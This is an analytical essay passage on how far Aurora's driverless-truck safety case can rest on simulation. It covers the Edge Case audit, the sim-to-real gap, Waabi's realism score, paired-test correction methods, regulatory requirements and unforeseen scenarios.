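Aurora does not say how much weight it gives simulation against track and road results. *Getting Ready for Driverless Operations* lists strong road performance, successful simulations and backup hardware as examples of evidence without ranking them. The weights in the readiness measure apply to claims, not to kinds of evidence. Aurora says it drives the "vast majority" of its miles virtually, but that describes the volume of testing. For example, a thousand simulated stops might count for less than ten stops on a track as evidence of how well the brakes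 work.

Giving each kind of test a single weight across the whole safety case might not make sense. Simulation is the only practical way to test thousands of near-collisions, while a claim about stopping distance needs physical measurements. Beuse and Lieu write that the framework deliberately sets out what Aurora must show and lets the engineering teams decide how. This is reasonable, but it means the important choices are in the definitions of done. Publishing a few of these, such as those for pedestrians and stopped vehicles, would show whether Aurora ever closes a driving claim using only simulation.

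### The Edge Case audit

In June 2026 Edge Case, a firm that specialises in the safety of autonomous systems, announced that it had audited Aurora's safety case. Aurora commissioned the audit in the first quarter of 2026, and it took three months. Edge Case reviewed the structure of the whole safety case and checked a sample of claims that it says it chose independently. It compared Aurora's work with NHTSA's list of safety elements and with industry standards, including UL 4600, which covers safety cases for autonomous products, and ISO 26262, which covers failures in vehicle electronics. It concluded that the safety case was "well-structured, substantively aligned with industry best practices, and actively maintained".

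Urmson, Aurora's chief executive, sits on Edge Case's board of directors. Edge Case says he does not help select specific projects, or review or influence its reports, and Truck News' *Third-party audit endorses Aurora's autonomous trucking safety case* (2026) reported that Aurora said the same. Clients routinely pay for their own audits, but a client's chief executive does not normally sit on the auditor's board. Even if Urmson stayed out of the work, the staff who did it knew that he was a director of their firm.

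The Edge Case audit was still a more direct check of the safety case than the audit Aurora commissioned from the testing company TÜV SÜD in 2024. TÜV SÜD examined Aurora's safety management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities and safety culture, and Aurora did not present this as a review of the safety case. The companies called the Edge Case audit one of the first comprehensive outside reviews of a self-driving safety case. Waymo (2025) had announced an independent audit of its own safety case programme the previous November.

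How much the audit proves depends on how closely Edge Case examined the evidence. Wagner (2026), in *Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets*, treats the argument and the quality of the evidence as separate stages of assessment, because a well-organised argument can rest on poor tests. Edge Case reviewed the whole structure but only some of the claims, and its announcement does not give the sample size. If 5 of 460 claims had weak evidence and the auditors checked 50 at random, they would miss all five about 56% of the time. Auditors who concentrated on the most critical claims would be more likely to find the serious problems.

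Neither company appears to have published the audit report. The announcement does not mention any weaknesses Edge Case found, any changes it asked Aurora to make, or whether Edge Case tested how accurately Aurora's simulator reproduces real sensors, trucks and drivers. The audit is therefore good evidence that Aurora maintains an organised safety case, but it does not show whether the simulation results in that case are valid.

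## How far simulation can stand in for road miles

Simulation can help estimate how often a truck will crash, but only together with information from the road. Engineers first divide driving into scenarios, such as a car cutting in or a person lying in the lane. For each scenario they need its frequency per mile, f, and the probability, p, that the truck crashes when it happens. Adding up all the scenarios gives the overall rate:

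crash rate = f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + f₃p₃ + …

Suppose a truck meets a dangerous kind of cut-in once per million miles, or 100 times per 100 million miles. In simulation it crashes in 1 of every 1,000 such cut-ins, so these cut-ins add 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 crashes per 100 million miles. The table shows how three mistakes would affect this invented estimate.

| Situation | Cut-ins per 100 million miles | Chance of a crash | Crashes per 100 million miles |
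|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| The real truck crashes ten times as often as the simulated one | 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 |
| The cut-in is ten times as common as engineers assumed | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| Engineers never thought of the cut-in | Not counted | Not tested | 0 in the estimate, whatever the true figure |

An error in frequency matters as much as an error in the chance of a crash. More simulation cannot correct an error in frequency, because frequencies have to be measured in real traffic. About five of these cut-ins would occur in Aurora's 5.3 million commercial miles, and a count of five is compatible with a true rate from about 0.3 to 2.2 per million miles.

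### Where the sim-to-real gap comes from

Simulation contributes most to the other half of the formula, the chance of a crash. Its estimate can be wrong because of the sim-to-real gap, the difference between how the truck behaves in simulation and how it would behave in the same situation on the road. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a review of 235 studies of this gap, describes two ways it can mislead engineers. A simulator that is more forgiving than reality creates false confidence by hiding failures, while a harsher one creates false alarms, so engineers spend time on faults that exist only in the simulator.

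Simulated sensor data are one source of the gap, and its size varies greatly between simulators and tasks. *WorkIng* (2026), a dataset of highway work zones, includes a test of planning software trained only on scenes from CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. On real roads, the software's planned paths were off by 7 to 9 metres and led to collisions in 5.5–7% of cases, about ten times worse than software also trained on real data. The experiment concerned training rather than testing, but it shows how differently software can respond to artificial and real scenes. By contrast, *RealEngine* (2025) describes a simulator that recreates real driving scenes, and software trained on real data scored within about 1% of its usual result when it planned from the simulated sensor data. Those tests were open-loop, however, so small errors could not build up as the vehicle moved.

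Simulated reactions by other road users are harder to check, because a log records only how drivers responded to what the truck actually did. Engineers can compare simulated drivers with real ones on average, but they can't confirm how a particular driver would have responded to a different manoeuvre.

A loaded truck also moves differently from a car. Waabi's *A Scalable Approach to Safety* (2023), a self-assessment by another developer of driverless trucks, describes a truck as weighing up to 80,000 pounds and measuring about 70 feet, with a joint between tractor and trailer. Braking distance and the risk of rolling over depend on the load. *nuTruck* (2026), a set of planning tests for electric trucks, includes a model of truck motion and rollover risk that closely matched the established program TruckSim over 15-second runs. But this only compares one model with another, and their results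 could match even if both were wrong about how a half-full trailer sways.

### A small car that failed in one world and not the other

The most direct way to measure the gap between simulation and the real world is to run the same test in both. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) did this in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, using a small car on indoor tracks and a simulated copy of the car and rooms. They tested two driving systems. One used a neural network to turn camera images directly into steering and throttle commands. The other detected obstacles with a lidar-like depth sensor and planned a path around them. They also ran a "mixed reality" version, in which the real car drove while software inserted simulated objects into its sensor data.

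| Test | System | Failures with the real car | Failures in simulation | Failures in mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles on straight sections | Camera | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Obstacles on straight sections | Depth sensor | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Obstacles on and just after a bend | Camera | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Obstacles on and just after a bend | Depth sensor | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
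| Unfamiliar room | Camera | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Unfamiliar room | Depth sensor | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

On the easy course, the simulator and the real car gave the same result every time. On the harder bend, the simulator showed camera-system failures that didn't happen on the real car, and it missed the depth-sensor system's four real failures. The number of runs was small, but if the depth-sensor system had been equally likely to fail in simulation and on the real car, there would have been only about a 4% chance of all four failures happening on the real car.

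The researchers then gave the planning software the exact positions of the obstacles, and the four real failures disappeared. Perception errors had therefore caused them, and the simulator's clean sensor data had hidden the problem. The simulated car also travelled 30% too far with the same throttle commands, and its left turns had a radius 45% too small.

Results from a toy-sized car with cheap sensors cannot show how large the gap is for Aurora, whose simulator and trucks are far more sophisticated. They do suggest that a simulator that matches reality on easy driving may not match it on difficult driving. In their 2026 review, Lambertenghi and colleagues found that only 61 of the 235 studies combined different types of measurement when assessing the gap, such as sensor accuracy and driving behaviour. The review covered peer-reviewed research and left out companies' own reports, so it may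 miss developers' internal work.

### Waabi's 99.7% score

Waabi, a Canadian company, has published a comparison for full-size trucks. Its founder and chief executive, Raquel Urtasun, explained the method in *Simulator realism* (2025). Waabi records a real drive, recreates the scene at one moment and starts a simulation from there with the same driving software. The simulated truck then makes its own decisions, and the other road users react. Afterwards Waabi measures how far the simulated path departed from the real one:

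realism score = (1 − average relative distance) × 100.

Waabi's average score was 99.7%. According to Transport Topics' *Waabi Says Virtual Robotrucks Give Real-World Results*, the company used many thousands of recorded snippets of about 20 seconds each, and Urtasun described the accuracy as 10 centimetres for every 30 metres travelled.

Comparing individual simulated drives with real ones is a stricter check than comparing overall statistics. Urtasun gives the example of a simulator that produces the right number of hard brakes for the wrong reason. The simulated truck might brake for pedestrians who are not there, while the real one brakes for scraps of tyre. Comparing individual drives would reveal this error even though the totals match.

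An average can still hide large errors in the tests that matter most. If 990 of 1,000 tests scored 99.9% and the other ten scored 79.9%, the average would be 99.7%, yet those ten might be the dangerous ones. The direction of the error matters too. At 30 metres per second a truck covers 600 metres in 20 seconds, and a 0.3% error over that distance would be 1.8 metres. That is a difference of 0.06 seconds if the error is along the road, but about half a lane if it is sideways.

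The five examples Urtasun published are routine manoeuvres, such as changing lanes to let traffic merge, and scored between 99.0% and 99.8%. Waabi told Transport Topics that its tests also included hard braking, but it did not publish separate scores for difficult situations. Jamie Shotton, chief scientist at the self-driving company Wayve, called the match a strong result but said without technical details "its significance is unclear".

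Paired tests also need a real drive to compare with, and real trucks seldom come close to crashing. Waabi describes a partial solution in *Mixed Reality Testing pushes the boundaries of AV safety*. A real truck drives on a closed track while its software responds to simulated traffic. This tests real brakes and steering in near-collisions without endangering anyone, and in the small-car experiment mixed reality reproduced the real failures well. Engineers still have to assume that the simulated drivers behave like real ones.

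### How many real tests a simulator can save

Paired tests can also be used to correct simulated results. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes a method that, in its simplest form, averages a large number of simulations and adds the average difference between reality and simulation in the paired tests. If real and simulated results usually rise and fall together, the corrected average is much more precise than an average of the real tests alone.

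The team tried this with 138 real drives through intersections, each paired with a simulation, and 781 more simulations. They estimated how close the vehicle came to others on average. Reaching the same precision without simulation would have taken 807 real drives, nearly six times as many.

The saving in real tests depends on the correlation ρ between real and simulated results. Even with unlimited simulation, the method needs a fraction 1 − ρ² of the real tests. The correlation was above 0.99 at the intersections. A correlation of 0.5 would save only a quarter of the real tests, and in an experiment with a four-legged robot, with a correlation of 0.07, the basic method saved almost none.

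This result does not justify dividing RAND's 275 million miles by six, because Luo and colleagues measured average driving and note that their method may not capture rare, dangerous failures. If the real vehicle never crashes in the paired tests, every real crash result is zero, and engineers cannot calculate how well simulated crashes predict real ones. They can use near misses instead, but then they need evidence that near misses and crashes are closely related.

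### How much Waabi, Waymo and Aurora rely on simulation

Waabi relies on simulation the most. In its 2023 self-assessment, the company said it reserved road testing mainly for final validation and acknowledged that its trucks' real performance "highly depends on how accurately Waabi World [its simulator] represents reality". Urtasun has since called simulation a very important part of the evidence for removing human drivers, but not the only part.

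Waymo combines simulation with a very large record of road driving. In *Simulation City* (2021), it wrote that events in simulation must be "predictive of what happens in the real world". Its newer simulator, built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, can generate scenes with tornadoes or wandering elephants. When Axios put critics' doubts to Waymo for *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026), the company cited 127 million driverless miles. It said its cars had about a tenth as many crashes with serious injuries or deaths as human drivers would have had over that distance. That record is direct evidence for the safety of Waymo's cars, regardless of the simulator's quality. It also gives Waymo far more real outcomes to check its simulated predictions against than Aurora has from 440,000 driverless miles.

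Aurora calls its approach "multi-modal", meaning that it combines virtual and road testing, with track tests in support. Combining them is sensible because each method has weaknesses, but it does not by itself show that the simulator is accurate. Aurora does not appear to have published any results showing that it is, and its safety report has no equivalent of Waabi's score. In November 2023 Magnus Wrenninge, who directs sensor simulation at Aurora, gave a talk at Stanford Electrical Engineering on how realistic simulation can show that driverless trucks are ready. The abstract calls such simulations essential for producing "key validation evidence" but gives no measurements.

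Aurora may well have these measurements, since it would need them to choose which simulated results to trust. The most useful one to publish would be the share of paired tests in which the simulated and real trucks got different verdicts, broken down by type of scenario because a single average would be much less informative.

### Critics who doubt that simulators can check themselves

Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University and a former adviser to NHTSA, told Axios that developers are not testing their simulators enough. She objects especially to companies using simulated data both to build AI-generated worlds and to validate them, which she called "the ultimate in hubris". Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, similarly asked where the ground truth is when one AI system trains another.

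They worry that testing can miss a simulator's errors when the driving software was trained in the same simulator. Suppose a simulator has wrongly learned that drivers always make room for a merging truck. Software trained there will learn to rely on this and will pass every merging test in that simulator, so the mistake would show up only among real drivers.

Neither critic mentions Aurora's simulator in the article, which is mainly about AI-generated worlds for robotaxis. Most of Aurora's perception tests use real recordings, which provide an independent check. Its artificial crash scenarios are more open to the criticism because Aurora uses them for both training and testing. Koopman co-founded Edge Case, then called Edge Case Research, which audited Aurora's safety case in 2026. He also led the original drafting of UL 4600, one of the standards used in that audit.

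According to Axios, Urtasun thinks developers should have to prove that a simulator is realistic before regulators use simulated driving tests to decide which vehicles are safe to deploy. She agrees with the critics on this point.

### What standards and regulators require

UL 4600 requires a developer that relies on simulation to justify that reliance in its safety case. The standard does not set a pass mark for the simulator, and the developer and its assessors largely decide how convincing the justification has to be.

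On 24 June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules require a safety case, monitoring after launch and credible testing, including validated virtual environments. Under the January draft, manufacturers must show that their track and road tests are credible, as well as their simulations, according to *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. An amendment proposed two weeks before the vote, listed by GlobalAutoRegs in *ADS* (2026), would have made manufacturers document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. This would address the common problem that a simulator may be accurate enough for lane changes on dry roads but not for emergency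 braking in the rain.

The European Union has required manufacturers to assess the credibility of their virtual tools since 2022, under its rules for approving fully automated vehicles. In the United States, self-assessments like Aurora's are voluntary, and manufacturers certify their own vehicles instead of seeking approval before sale. The UN adopted its rules in two forms. The one that concerns the United States, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, would bind American manufacturers only if NHTSA wrote it into federal rules. At a UN meeting in January 2026, the American representative praised the draft and said the United States intended to publish it for public comment, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

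The UN's draft rules also leave room for judgement. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, notes that the draft relies on the safety case rather than a single performance threshold. A company could therefore satisfy the rules with a well-documented simulator whose errors an assessor considers tolerable.

### Scenarios that nobody has imagined

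Validating the simulator would not solve the problem in the last row of the table, where a missing scenario adds nothing to the estimated crash rate. Koopman told Axios that even the best simulators can't anticipate every random hazard. Aurora tries to address this with its Behavior Safety Analysis Framework, or BeSafe. It resembles the method in ISO 21448, a standard on hazards that arise when a system has no fault but cannot handle a situation. BeSafe sorts scenarios into four areas.

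| | The Aurora Driver can handle it safely | The Aurora Driver cannot handle it safely |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora knows about it | Area 1: a disabled vehicle on the shoulder | Area 2: an icy road |
| Aurora does not know about it | Area 4: a helicopter landing on the highway | Area 3: an oversized load that developers had never considered |

Aurora aims to shrink Area 3 by looking for unknown dangers through analysis, guided brainstorming, simulation, and driving on tracks and roads. When it finds one, it moves the scenario to Area 2. Engineers then improve the system or restrict where it drives, after which the scenario can count as safe.

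Brainstorming can bring in people with different experience, but it produces only scenarios that somebody thinks of. Automatic scenario generation depends a little less on imagination. In *Scaling simulation*, Aurora wrote that a single operating area might need hundreds of thousands of scenarios and described software that generates them in bulk. Such software can find a dangerous combination of a curve, a slow car and a narrow shoulder that no engineer would have written down, but it can combine only elements already in the simulator.

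Aurora expects its perception software to track objects it does not recognise. In the company's example, the truck could steer around a helicopter without having trained on one. This general ability protects against many unknown hazards. Engineers could test it by keeping whole categories of object out of training and then placing them in the truck's path. However, the software may detect an unfamiliar object and still fail to predict how it will move.

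Aurora describes Area 3 as the core challenge and accepts that it leaves some risk. Nobody can list the scenarios in it, but road driving can give a rough idea of how often the truck will meet something new. A statistical rule developed by Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimates this from the number of event types that have appeared exactly once. Suppose that Aurora's trucks recorded 2,000 unusual events in a million miles, and 40 of them were of a type seen only once. Aurora should then expect roughly 40 events of new types in the next million miles. Most would probably be harmless, but engineers could track whether the number fell over time.

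Aurora does not appear to publish such a figure, which can only come from real driving. It would probably rise again when Aurora entered a region with unfamiliar traffic or weather, so each large expansion of the ODD would need new road miles.
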